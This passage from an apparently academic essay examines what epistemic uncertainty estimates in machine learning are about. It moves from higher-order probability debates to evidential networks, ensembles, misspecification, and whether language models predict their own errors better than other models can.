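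Brian Skyrms took the opposite side in 1980, arguing that an accurate account of belief needs higher-order probabilities. He and Hugh Mellor held that these capture psychological facts that ordinary probabilities miss. In Kyburg's example, someone gives a probability of 0.8 that a woman will choose a blue tie to go with her blue suit, but is at most 50% confident in that figure. Skyrms also showed that constraints on higher-order probabilities yield Richard Jeffrey's rule for revising beliefs when new evidence makes something more probable without making it certain. Haim Gaifman developed a formal system for such probabilities in *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (1986). He remarked that knowledge of probabilities appears to be the basic kind of knowledge the experimental sciences now provide, which is a reason to treat probabilities as things one can be uncertain about.

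Kyburg replied that the second level is dispensable. Let *P*<sub>*i*</sub> be the candidate first-order distributions and *PP*(*P*<sub>*i*</sub>) the second-order probability that *P*<sub>*i*</sub> is the right one. A person's probability for an outcome *w* must then be

*P*(*w*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *PP*(*P*<sub>*i*</sub>) *P*<sub>*i*</sub>(*w*)

since otherwise a clever bettor could exploit the mismatch. When the person weighs up possible actions, the same products *PP*(*P*<sub>*i*</sub>) *P*<sub>*i*</sub>(*w*) appear in the calculation, and they are just ordinary probabilities for pairs of *i* and *w*. In Kyburg's example, *i* is the way a die is loaded and *w* is the result of the tenth toss. How the die is loaded is one more unknown fact about the die, and nobody needs a special kind of probability for it.

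Kyburg's argument shows that the notation is optional, but it doesn't establish which reading is right. The formula is the same whether *i* stands for the loading of the die, which makes the second level about the die, or for what a person might now believe, which makes it about the person.

*Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems*, a paper from the same decade, adds a worry about a regress. If people need second-order probabilities because they are unsure of their first-order ones, they may be unsure of the second-order ones too. Stopping at any level looks suspicious, because it makes that level certain when the one below is not. The regress is most troubling if each level describes doubt about the level below. It is less pressing on the chance reading, because a belief about how a die is loaded can be rough without anyone holding a further belief about it.

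### Pearl's contingencies

In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987), the computer scientist Judea Pearl doubted the present-credence reading of second-order probabilities because a person has only one state of certainty about a given event at a time. If the mind had a thermometer for measuring the certainty of statements, a second-order probability would seem to require a second thermometer to measure the first.

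Pearl's account builds on de Finetti's. It holds that being unsure of a probability means being aware of contingencies, which are conditions that may well hold and would change the forecast if they did. In one example, a coin comes from the basement of a dishonest gambler. It has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. The forecast for heads is 0.5, with a variance of 0.002 across the three cases. An ordinary coin has the same forecast but almost no variance, because hardly anything that could be learned about it before the toss would change the forecast.

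This looks like the future-credence reading, except that Pearl excluded consequences of the event from the contingencies. Suppose a hidden bell will ring if and only if the coin lands heads. Hearing the bell would move the forecast from 0.5 to 1, but the bell has to be excluded because learning that it exists makes nobody less sure of the 0.5.

Pearl used a medical example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A patient referred to a specialist has a 10% chance of stomach cancer. After asking many questions, the specialist will be more confident in that figure, even if it is still 10%. If the patient instead refuses to answer, the specialist's credence will not change because no more evidence will arrive, but this does not make the specialist more confident in the 10%. Pearl concluded that confidence depends on how varied one's beliefs about the patient's condition are, not on whether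 further observations are available.

The stubborn patient is easy to explain if the specialist's possible future beliefs are a way of measuring how many conditions the patient might have, but would be hard to explain if the spread were simply about those beliefs. Pearl describes a statement of probability as the report of a mental event, the calculation that produced the figure, which fits the self-directed view. But in his examples, the uncertainty in the result comes from a coin or a patient. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) restates in modern terms the position that higher-order probabilities exist but follow entirely from the original model of events.

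### Why outcomes do not teach a network its ignorance

Pearl also complained, partly about Dempster–Shafer theory, that a theory of confidence is empty until it specifies how observations produce confidence. Evidential networks do specify this, since they are trained to minimize a penalty on labelled examples. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined whether this procedure works.

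For ordinary probability forecasts, the squared and log penalties are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting the true probability. Training on coin flips can therefore teach a network the chance of heads, even though nobody observes that chance directly. Bengs and colleagues asked whether a penalty could also teach a network to report a distribution over chances that faithfully represents its uncertainty.

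The obvious method is to average the ordinary penalty over the reported distribution. With *y* equal to 1 for heads and 0 for tails, *m* for the average of the distribution and *v* for its variance, the averaged squared penalty is

E[(*y* − θ)²] = (*y* − *m*)² + *v*

For Beta(2,2) the penalty is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, whichever way the coin lands, and for Beta(51,51) it is about 0.252. The person who has seen only two tosses can therefore reduce the penalty by pretending to have seen a hundred, or reduce it to 0.25 by claiming certainty that the coin is fair. The variance term in Sensoy and colleagues' penalty has the same effect.

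Developers counteract this by adding a second penalty for moving away from an even spread. They choose the penalty's weight, λ, which then largely determines how spread out the distribution is. Bengs and colleagues simulated ten tosses of a fair coin and measured the spread of the best-scoring distribution on a scale where complete certainty is 0 and an even spread is 9.967. The result was 0 with λ = 0, about 7.4 with λ = 0.1 and 9.958 with λ = 10. They also found that, for a fair coin, guesses near 0.5 all score about equally well, so a learner gains little by concentrating its distribution. A flat distribution may therefore mean only that the choice of prediction hardly affects the score.

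The same three researchers generalized the argument in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023). They concluded that there seems to be no loss function that rewards an honest report of epistemic uncertainty in the way that proper scoring rules reward an honest forecast. The central difficulty follows from their definition of the expected score. Let *L*(*Q̂*, *y*) be any penalty for reporting the distribution *Q̂* when the outcome is *y*. If a person's honest belief is *Q*, with average *m*, the penalty they expect is

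E<sub>θ∼*Q*</sub> E<sub>*y*∼θ</sub>[*L*(*Q̂*, *y*)] = *m* *L*(*Q̂*, 1) + (1 − *m*) *L*(*Q̂*, 0)

The right-hand side depends on the average of *Q* but not on its width. For both people with coins it is ½*L*(*Q̂*, 1) + ½*L*(*Q̂*, 0), so the same reports are best for both. No penalty can therefore make Beta(2,2) the uniquely best report for the first person and Beta(51,51) the uniquely best report for the second. A penalty can still reward an honest average, but it must either score all widths equally or favor some width regardless of what the person knows.

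The argument depends on scoring each report against one outcome. The two people give heads the same probability on a single toss but give different probabilities to two heads in a row, so a proper scoring rule for pairs of tosses would give them different incentives. A coin is easy to toss twice, but Bengs and colleagues point out that a training set usually contains at most one outcome for any particular input, such as one label for a photograph of a particular animal in a particular pose.

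### Corrections and repairs

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found a mistake in the 2022 paper. Two of its three theorems rely on giving the entropy of a point-like distribution as 0, when for a continuous quantity it is −∞. After correction, one of the theorems no longer holds. But Shen and colleagues' own result is more damaging to evidential methods. For a broad family of them, based on the log penalty, the best-scoring output for an input *x* is

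Dir(α₀ + η(*x*)/λ)

where η(*x*) contains the true class probabilities and α₀ is usually 1 for every class. The number of training examples does not appear. For a fair coin, λ = 0.5 gives Beta(2,2) and λ = 0.01 gives Beta(51,51), whether the network has learned from a hundred tosses or a million. A developer could get the correct answer after *N* tosses by setting λ to 1/*N*, but then the developer has counted the tosses and told the network the result. Bengs and colleagues had already objected that letting λ fall as the data grow would control the uncertainty from outside. When Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on increasing amounts of real data, accuracy improved but the estimates of epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

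Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared the uncertainty estimates of evidential networks with the variation caused by limited data. To measure that variation, they trained an ordinary network on each of 100 fresh samples from the same synthetic source and recorded how much the predictions varied. Evidential networks of the same design gave quite different ranges, especially for inputs outside the training data. When the penalty applied only to the averaged forecast, repeated training on the same data could also give very different distributions. This is expected, because such a penalty can't distinguish between distributions with the same average, such as Beta(2,2) and Beta(51,51). Jürgens and colleagues describe λ as fixing an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples. They conclude that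 the estimates have at most a relative meaning, with a higher estimate suggesting a less familiar input.

The best defense of evidential methods is that they are fast and often good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues accept this but attribute the detection to training, which makes *S* large for familiar inputs and, in some versions, small for examples of unfamiliar ones. An existing type of detector that isn't designed to measure epistemic uncertainty does almost the same thing. In tests on the image dataset CIFAR-10, reducing λ always improved detection, although it also moved the target distribution further toward certainty. A method called PostNet makes the link with familiarity explicit by calculating evidence from the density of similar training examples, so the evidence approximates a count of them. This seems a sensible way to give the word "evidence" its ordinary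 meaning, but Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage on real data.

A more successful repair was to train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The resulting network performed at or near the top in both detecting unfamiliar images and identifying wrong answers, and its epistemic uncertainty fell as the data increased. However, this method requires training extra networks, which evidential methods were supposed to avoid.

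Shen and colleagues present this as a limit on the 2023 impossibility result, and they are right that the result does not cover it, because the evidential network now learns its uncertainty from the other networks' predicted probabilities instead of from labels. But, as already noted in the 2022 paper, training on probabilities instead of labels would give a learner an incentive to concentrate its distribution properly. The fix therefore confirms that the information about ignorance has to come from something other than single outcomes.

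Manchingal and colleagues argue that a single probability distribution cannot fully express ignorance. They would keep a second level of uncertainty but represent it more generally, by extending Bayesian methods with formats such as credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions with no weights attached. They report better accuracy and better detection of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10 than with Bayesian networks and ensembles. A model using a credal set might give the probability of heads as a range from 0.4 to 0.6, but this may be a range of chances or a range of credences, so the question of what the uncertainty is about remains. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) derives uncertainty measures for credal sets and second-order distributions within one framework, which also suggests that the choice of format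 does not answer that question.

### What the views can make of the result

The impossibility result seems at first to support the view that a model's epistemic uncertainty is about the model itself. Bengs and colleagues write that epistemic uncertainty "is not a property of the data or the data-generating process" and that it has no ground truth. If it were about the world, one might expect a network to learn from observations how much of it to report.

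But this confuses who is uncertain with what they are uncertain about. A coin toss doesn't show whether the person watching has seen two earlier tosses or a hundred. The number they have seen is a fact about them, but the belief they formed from those tosses can still be about the coin.

The result is also a problem for the self-directed view, because evidential networks looked like its best example. In the ideal case that Shen and colleagues describe, a network trained on a thousand photographs and one trained on a million would give the same epistemic uncertainty for the same familiar photograph, so the estimate does not track how much the network has learned. Direct error prediction avoids this problem because the predictor is trained on the main model's actual errors. A defender of the self-directed view should therefore rely on error predictors rather than evidential networks.

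The result is easier to reconcile with the world-directed view. On the chance reading, the width of Beta(2,2) comes from a prior and two tosses, and there is no reason to expect a penalty on the next toss to replace that inference. Bengs and colleagues similarly conclude that learning at this level seems to be necessarily Bayesian and to need a prior. But an evidential network's output has the form of a belief about chances without coming from such an inference. Someone who holds the world-directed view must either treat the output's width as a mistaken belief about chances or deny that it is a belief about them at all.

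On the use-based view, the form of an output need not determine what it is about. If a system uses *S* to set aside unfamiliar photographs, and succeeds because *S* is low for them, then *S* is about familiarity, even if its designers call it evidence. The same number can therefore be a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty and a good detector of unfamiliar photographs. Whether "unfamiliar" describes the photograph or the network's training depends on what the system does next. If it discards the photograph as a probable camera fault, its success depends on the photograph being abnormal, but if it passes the photograph to a second network trained on other animals, what matters is that the first network wasn't trained for it.

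## What would make an estimate of epistemic uncertainty wrong

An uncertainty estimate can be good for one purpose and poor for another, so calling it wrong requires saying what it should have matched. That choice matters to the dispute over whether a model's uncertainty is about the model itself, because what would make a state incorrect helps show what the state is about.

### Four standards

Researchers can compare a Bayesian method's estimate with the exact posterior for the same prior and data. By this standard, the estimate is wrong if its predictions vary more or less than the exact posterior's. This suits the world-directed view, on which the posterior is a belief about how the data arise. But the comparison tests only whether the method follows Bayes' rule, so an estimate can pass even if its prior excludes the truth.

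An estimate of epistemic uncertainty can also be judged by how much the model's uncertainty would fall with more data. If the estimate is 0.2 bits, the entropy of the model's prediction should fall by about 0.2 bits once it has learned all it can. By this standard, the estimate is a forecast of the model's own future predictions, which fits the view that the uncertainty is about the model itself. A follower of de Finetti could answer that it is instead a forecast of the data still to come.

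Excess error, the extra penalty a model incurs because of its ignorance, suits the self-directed view best, but it is a harsh standard for single cases. Someone who has seen one head and one tail gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads, with a disagreement term of 0.158 bits. If the coin is fair, the forecast is perfect and its excess error is zero, but that doesn't mean the person should have been more certain after two tosses. The standard is fairer when averaged over many cases.

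Finally, an estimate might have to match the spread over repeated training, as in Jürgens and colleagues' test with 100 fresh samples of data. This spread describes the training procedure rather than the particular network it produced, so it fits the self-directed view only if the "self" includes the procedure. The use-based view can accept any of the four standards, depending on how the system uses the estimate.

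### A straight line through a curve

A simple case separates these standards. Suppose the true relation is *y* = *x*², where *x* is uniform between −1 and 1 and the noise in *y* has a standard deviation of 0.1. A developer who knows the size of the noise fits a straight line, *y* = *a* + *bx*, to 10,000 points, starting from a flat prior on *a* and *b*. The line with the lowest expected squared error has

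*b* = Cov(*x*, *x*²)/Var(*x*) = 0 and *a* = E[*x*²] = 1/3

so the best line is the constant 1/3. The posterior standard deviation of the line's height at *x* is about

(0.1/√10,000) × √(1 + 3*x*²)

which is 0.001 at *x* = 0. The true average of *y* there is 0, so the line is wrong by 1/3, more than 300 times the reported uncertainty.

| Standard | Correct value at *x* = 0 | Verdict on the reported 0.001 |
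|---|---|---|
| **Exact posterior** | 0.001 | Right |
| **Drop with unlimited data** (square root of the fall in variance) | 0.001 | Right |
| **Spread over new datasets** | 0.003 | Too low by a factor of three |
| **Spread over new seeds on the same data** | 0 | Too high |
| **The model's own error** | 0.333 | Too low by a factor of over 300 |

Retraining the model on a new dataset each time gives intercepts with a standard deviation of about 0.003, because the curve adds to the scatter of the points around the line and the model allows only for the noise. If only the seed changes, every completed run finds the same line, so an ensemble of these lines would have no disagreement.

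The figure of 0.001 is nearly right as a measure of uncertainty about which line is best, since the fitted intercept will usually be within a few thousandths of 1/3, but it is badly wrong as a measure of the model's own error. Statisticians call the cause misspecification, meaning that the hypothesis space does not contain the truth.

The posterior is also badly wrong about the world, so the case does not clearly favor the world-directed view. It assigns nearly all its probability to *y* averaging about 1/3 at *x* = 0. Defenders of the view therefore have to say whether the estimate is about the best line or the true relation. The best line is an awkward choice because it depends on how the developer collects the data. If *x* ran only from 0 to 1, the best line through the same curve would be *y* = *x* − 1/6.

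If the developer let the program estimate the noise as well, it would estimate a standard deviation of about 0.31 instead of 0.1, treating the curve as noise. *Position* found the same error in a deep ensemble. Its test function changed steeply on the left, where there was hardly any noise, and was smooth but noisy on the right. The networks failed to fit the steep part, where the ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was too high and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low. The paper attributes this to regularization (penalties and other methods that keep a network's function simple), which can cause such errors even when the hypothesis space contains the true function.

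Adding an *x*² term to the line would remove nearly all of its error. At *x* = 0, the real error would fall from 0.333 to about 0.0015, but the posterior standard deviation would rise from 0.001 to 0.0015. Anyone who chose the model with the lower epistemic uncertainty would therefore choose the line, even though it is far less accurate.

### Predicting what more data would do

An estimate can also miss its standard for reasons other than misspecification. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* found the disagreement term unreliable on little data in two simple models, even though both allow exact Bayesian inference. One predicted tosses of a fair coin, and the other predicted draws from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. After 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, the researchers compared the disagreement term with the actual fall in entropy that unlimited data would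 bring. The squared error, averaged over 50 random seeds, shrank as the data grew.

A single toss shows how the large early errors arise. Someone who starts out considering every bias of the coin equally likely and then sees one head gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. The entropy of that forecast is 0.918 bits and the disagreement term is 0.197 bits, so the person expects unlimited tosses to reduce the entropy to 0.721 bits. But the coin is fair, so the entropy would instead rise by 0.082 bits, to 1 bit. If the coin had two heads, it would fall by 0.918 bits. The estimate is the correct average over all the coins this person thinks possible, but it can be far off for any one of them.

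The disagreement term still guides data collection well. In the paper's active-learning tests, choosing examples by disagreement gave better results than choosing them by the entropy of the prediction, although entropy was often the better estimate of the long-run fall. The paper explains this by noting that disagreement also estimates how much information the next observation will give about the model's parameters. In the two simple models, disagreement estimated this short-run gain more accurately than the long-run fall, and an active-learning program usually looks only a step or so ahead. The paper does not claim that this holds in general, but it would explain why disagreement can be useful for choosing the next label even when it predicts the long-run fall poorly.

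Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when a learner knows nothing, which people usually represent by an even spread over all possible chances. But for a yes-or-no question, the disagreement term is only 0.28 bits for that spread, and it is highest for a learner who has already narrowed the chance down to 0 or 1. The term also changes when a belief shifts without widening. It is 0.039 bits for an even spread from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.043 bits for one from 0.45 to 0.85.

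Wimmer and colleagues accept that these numbers are mathematically correct, and conclude that the term measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. This is a good objection to using the term as a measure of how little a model has learned, but not to using it as an estimate of excess error. A learner who thinks every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely will forecast 0.5, and for most of those chances that forecast has little excess error.

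Their experiments are harder to dismiss. They trained ensembles of ten networks on two standard image sets, using between 1% and 100% of the training data. With little data, the networks were inaccurate and had plenty left to learn, yet their estimated epistemic uncertainty was mostly low. Estimated aleatoric uncertainty, which should not depend on the amount of data, often started high and fell as data was added. They also shrank the images to 3 × 3 pixels, and accuracy collapsed while the ensembles' epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. A different approximation to the posterior gave more sensible estimates on one of the image sets, so the problem is partly how the predictions were produced, not only the formula.

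### Separating the two estimates

If the two terms of the entropy formula measure different things, one should sometimes be high when the other is low. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran each method with five seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found a strong correlation between the two terms, at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions.

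Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet, so models have learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among human labellers, and got a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found two scores that correlated at only 0.15, one from a detector that measures how far a photograph is from the training data and the other from an ordinary network.

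The high correlations do not show which of the two estimates is wrong. The test for epistemic uncertainty was whether a score was higher for artificially corrupted photographs, and that test is not one of the four standards. The winning detector had also been trained on corruptions of the same severity, and it lost its lead when the corruption got worse.

### When training removes the disagreement

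*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* shows that better training can make an ensemble's estimate worse. In its experiment, a hidden setting has two equally likely values. The network sees only coin flips unrelated to the setting, but it must predict a label that matches the setting 90% of the time. In a faithful set of hypotheses, half would give the label a probability of 0.9 and half would give it 0.1. Their disagreement would be 0.368 nats (about 0.53 bits), and no number of coin flips would reduce it.

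The paper reports ten runs of an experiment that trained ensembles of eight networks on this problem. The networks' average disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because each network learned to give the best single forecast, 0.5. The epistemic uncertainty remained, but it was now part of each forecast, so the entropy formula counted it as noise. Calibration tests would not reveal the problem, since a forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated here.

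Averaging has a similar effect. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) proves that when each member of an ensemble is itself an ensemble, disagreement between the members shrinks toward zero as the members grow. Suppose half of all networks give a probability of 0.9 and half give 0.1. Averages of 100 randomly chosen networks come out near 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The paper demonstrates the effect with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. If a very large network works like an average of many smaller ones, several such networks could agree closely on a question that their training data don't settle.

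Disagreement can also be too high. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* considers ensembles of linear models with more weights than examples (60 weights and 20 examples in its experiment). Training never changes the combinations of weights that the examples do not constrain, so these keep their random starting values. Doubling the scale of the starting values quadruples the variance of the predictions on the same data. The ensemble gives the correct Bayesian answer only if the starting scale happens to match the prior's.

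These results are a particular problem for the world-directed view of ensembles, because in these cases the disagreement among members does not show what the data leave undetermined.

### Larger language models as the standard

Nobody knows the true probability of the next word in ordinary text, so excess error cannot be measured directly. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If a small model is uncertain and a large one is nearly certain, the paper counts the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. For example, a model that is unsure which word follows "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks a piece of knowledge, whereas "Vänern is" has many possible continuations, and more knowledge would not settle which one comes next.

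They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the small model's internal activity whether the large model would be certain. One pair was LLaMA models with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. The test text included Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, so the large model could not have memorized them. Because the two models' uncertainties are strongly correlated, the researchers also trained probes on words for which the small model was about equally uncertain. The probes scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on Wikipedia scored above 0.8 on other material, such as computer code.

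The small model's activity therefore contains information about what a better model could have predicted, which need not be information about the small model. The words that only the large model could predict were often dates, names and technical terms, so a probe could do well by detecting that a specific fact should come next. The probes' success on code makes a crude version of this explanation less likely. Using the large model as the standard is also imperfect, as Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge, because anything neither model has learned counts as noise.

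*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) applies the same idea to ensembles. It divides the average excess error of an ensemble's members into a visible part, which disagreement between them can reveal, and an invisible part, which it cannot. Squared error gives a simple version. If the true temperature is 20 degrees and three models forecast 22, 23 and 24, their average squared error is 9.67. The visible part is the variance of the forecasts, 0.67. The invisible part is the squared error of their average, 9, which the models share.

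In 72 comparisons of public language models, disagreement fell slowly with size, in proportion to *N*<sup>−γ</sup> for a model with *N* parameters, with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20. The comparisons used web text from August 2026 to limit overlap with the training data. Invisible error fell faster than disagreement. In one family of models, the fitted exponents are 0.162 for disagreement and 0.240 for invisible error, so a model ten times larger would have about 31% less disagreement and 42% less invisible error. Disagreement would then account for a growing share of the error as models get larger. How fast that share grows is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how predictable text inherently is.

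For individual passages, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used larger reference models, much as Ahdritz and colleagues did. Among the larger public models, disagreement predicted the gap to the reference model better than either a single model's entropy or a probe like the one Ahdritz and colleagues trained. This is the best evidence so far that disagreement partly tracks excess error in language models.

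Two other results fit less well with the remaining standards. In a family of small models that the researchers trained, disagreement changed little with more data after an early phase. This counts against treating disagreement as the uncertainty that more data would remove. Disagreement also depended on how much training the models shared. According to the fitted formula, two models that share the first half of their training would disagree about 63% less than two models trained separately. A developer who saves money by splitting one run into several late in training will therefore get a lower estimate of epistemic uncertainty, whatever the models have learned.

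### Whether there is anything to check against

Some researchers doubt that a distribution over probabilities can be right or wrong. Jessica, in *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, a 2024 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that we can check a predicted label against the actual label and a predicted probability against a frequency, but that a distribution over probabilities has no ground truth because there is "no such distribution beyond our conception of it". This view is consistent with the proof that no penalty on single outcomes rewards honest reports of such a distribution.

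Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, nevertheless proposes a test. Take all the cases for which a system gives the same distribution of probabilities, with mean *m* and variance *v*, and let *c* be the actual frequency of the outcome among them. The system passes if *v* equals the average squared distance of its probabilities from *c*. That distance is

*v* + (*m* − *c*)²

so the system passes exactly when *m* = *c*. The width of the distribution makes no difference. If half the patients in a group have a disease, a system whose hypotheses give 0.4 and 0.6 passes, and so does one whose hypotheses give 0.1 and 0.9. Hoarau proves a consequence of this, which is that in a system that passes, the width carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean already gives. The test is stricter than ordinary calibration, because it must hold separately for every distribution the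 system reports, but it cannot show which width is correct.

A researcher who replied to Jessica's post suggests a way to do that when several people can label the same case. Suppose a system reports, for each of many photographs, that the chance of a "yes" label is either 0.1 or 0.9. If some of the photographs do have a chance of 0.1 and the rest 0.9, two independent labels for the same photograph should agree in 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of cases. If the chances are 0.4 and 0.6, they should agree in 52%. Repeated labels can therefore show which width is right. This test suits the world-directed view because it compares the report with how the chances vary between photographs. It doesn't work when all the cases depend on one unknown fact, such as which gill color means poison.

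### Wrong about the error, or not about it

An estimate that doesn't match a standard misrepresents something only if the standard measures what the estimate is about. A compass near a magnet is wrong about north, which is what it is meant to show. But a mismatch between a thermometer's readings and the humidity is not an error, because the thermometer measures temperature.

If the hypothesis space contains the truth and the prior is sound, the posterior variance equals the model's expected squared error. In this respect, the variance represents the model's error, and misspecification would make it misrepresent that error.

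The straight line gives a strong reason to doubt this. With known noise and a flat prior, the program calculates the 0.001 from the size of the noise and the 10,000 values of *x*, without using the values of *y*. About 500 of the points have an *x* within 0.05 of zero, and nearly all of them lie far below the line. If they had been scattered around the line, the figure would still have been 0.001. The plainest evidence of the line's error therefore cannot affect the figure, so it is hard to see how the figure could be about that error. The same evidence would affect an error predictor trained on separate examples, which would estimate the excess squared error at *x* = 0 to be about 0.11.

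In neural networks, unlike in the previous case, disagreement between members does depend on the labels, and a defender of the self-directed view can raise this as an objection. The language-model results also show that disagreement follows part of the excess error. But mistakes that all the members share don't add to the disagreement. The defender could say that disagreement is only about the part of the error it follows, which would make it an accurate estimate of something much narrower than the model's ignorance.

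On the use-based view, the answer depends on how a system uses the number. If a machine tool treats the 0.001 as the margin of error for a cut, the number is about the line's error, and it is wrong. The real error is far larger, so the tool will ruin the part. If another program uses the same calculation only to decide where one more measurement would help most in estimating the line, the curve does not make the number wrong.

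## Whether language models know their own errors better than others do

A predictor trained on a model's mistakes can be about that model, but an outside company could train one just as well. If a model's confidence draws on its own state, the model itself, or a classifier that reads its internal activity, should predict its errors better than another model can. This would be evidence of privileged access, which means having information about oneself that an observer with the same outside evidence lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that privileged access determines whether a model's report depends on hidden internal states or on inference from public evidence.

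In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose that a system introspects only if it reports its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. By this test, a person who learns they have a fever by reading a thermometer is not introspecting, because anyone else who reads it can report the fever just as reliably.

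Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. Sampling temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered "high", whatever the actual temperature was. They were also no more accurate at judging their own temperature than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence.

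### "Is this answer true?" and "Do I know the answer?"

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested two ways to measure a language model's confidence, using models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the first, they asked the model whether an answer it had proposed was true, and called the probability it gave to "true" P(True). In the second, they trained an extra output to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". The correct value of P(IK) for a question is the share of the model's sampled answers to that question that are right.

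Suppose two models are asked for the capital of Peru, and one answers "Lima" in seven of ten samples while the other does so in two of ten. The correct value of P(IK) is 0.7 for the first model and 0.2 for the second. The correct value of P(True) for the answer "Lima" is 1 for both, because it depends only on whether Lima is the capital of Peru.

Kadavath and colleagues describe P(True) as addressing a question about the world, even when the model proposed the answer. In their setup, the model could not distinguish text it had written from text supplied by someone else. They call P(IK) "really a question about the model", but add in a footnote that the model might only be learning how hard a question is in general.

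To address this worry, they compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. When they swapped the records used to train P(IK), they found a small effect in the same direction. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a source that helped to answer the question, so it responds to more than the question's difficulty. But an outsider who read the prompt would see the source too.

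Later researchers treat the "Do I know?" question as a way to measure epistemic uncertainty. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) ask a model whether it can answer a question and take its probability of "Yes" before it writes anything. They say they aim to measure mostly the model's epistemic uncertainty. They score the method by the chance that a randomly chosen question the model answers correctly gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen one it gets wrong, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. For the small model Phi-3, the method scored 0.65 on trivia and 0.53 on math word problems.

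### Llama and Qwen predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made a more direct comparison with two models of similar size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Both models answered questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The researchers then trained each model to predict which answers would be correct, both its own and the other's. They used about 10,000 questions for training and 3,500 for testing. In one version the predictor saw only the question, and in the other it also saw the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with the ranking score described above in brackets:

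| | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama predicts Llama** | 77.6% (0.747) | 80.7% (0.788) |
| **Qwen predicts Llama** | 78.2% (0.753) | 84.4% (0.875) |
| **Qwen predicts Qwen** | 83.1% (0.763) | 84.6% (0.838) |
| **Llama predicts Qwen** | 82.8% (0.732) | 84.4% (0.784) |

When the answer was hidden, Llama was no better than Qwen at predicting whether Llama would succeed. The percentages are weak evidence because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always guessed "correct" would have done about as well as either model. The ranking scores are more informative because such a predictor would score only 0.5.

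Qwen is also the stronger model, which could hide any advantage Llama has in predicting itself. Averaging over both targets removes this problem, because each model counts once as a predictor of itself and once as a predictor of the other. With the answer hidden, the average ranking score is 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for predicting the other model, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 3,500 questions. With the answer shown, self-prediction scores lower than predicting the other model, at 0.813 against 0.830.

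The worse result with the answer shown is unsurprising, because a model that answers wrongly because it lacks a fact will usually still lack it when checking the answer, while another model may have it. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models tend to find their own answers more plausible.

Training might have hidden some self-knowledge that the models started with, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without training them for the task. The ranking scores averaged 0.685 when the models judged themselves and 0.694 when they judged one another. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five models, and it predicted the other four better than it predicted itself.

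The best predictor in Xiao and colleagues' study was a Qwen3-8B trained on the answers of eight models, including its own. On average, it was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than predictors trained on a single model's answers. It predicted Qwen3-8B's answers with 83.4% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own answers. It was also slightly better at predicting Phi-3-mini's answers than a predictor trained on that model, even though its own training data included no answers from Phi-3-mini.

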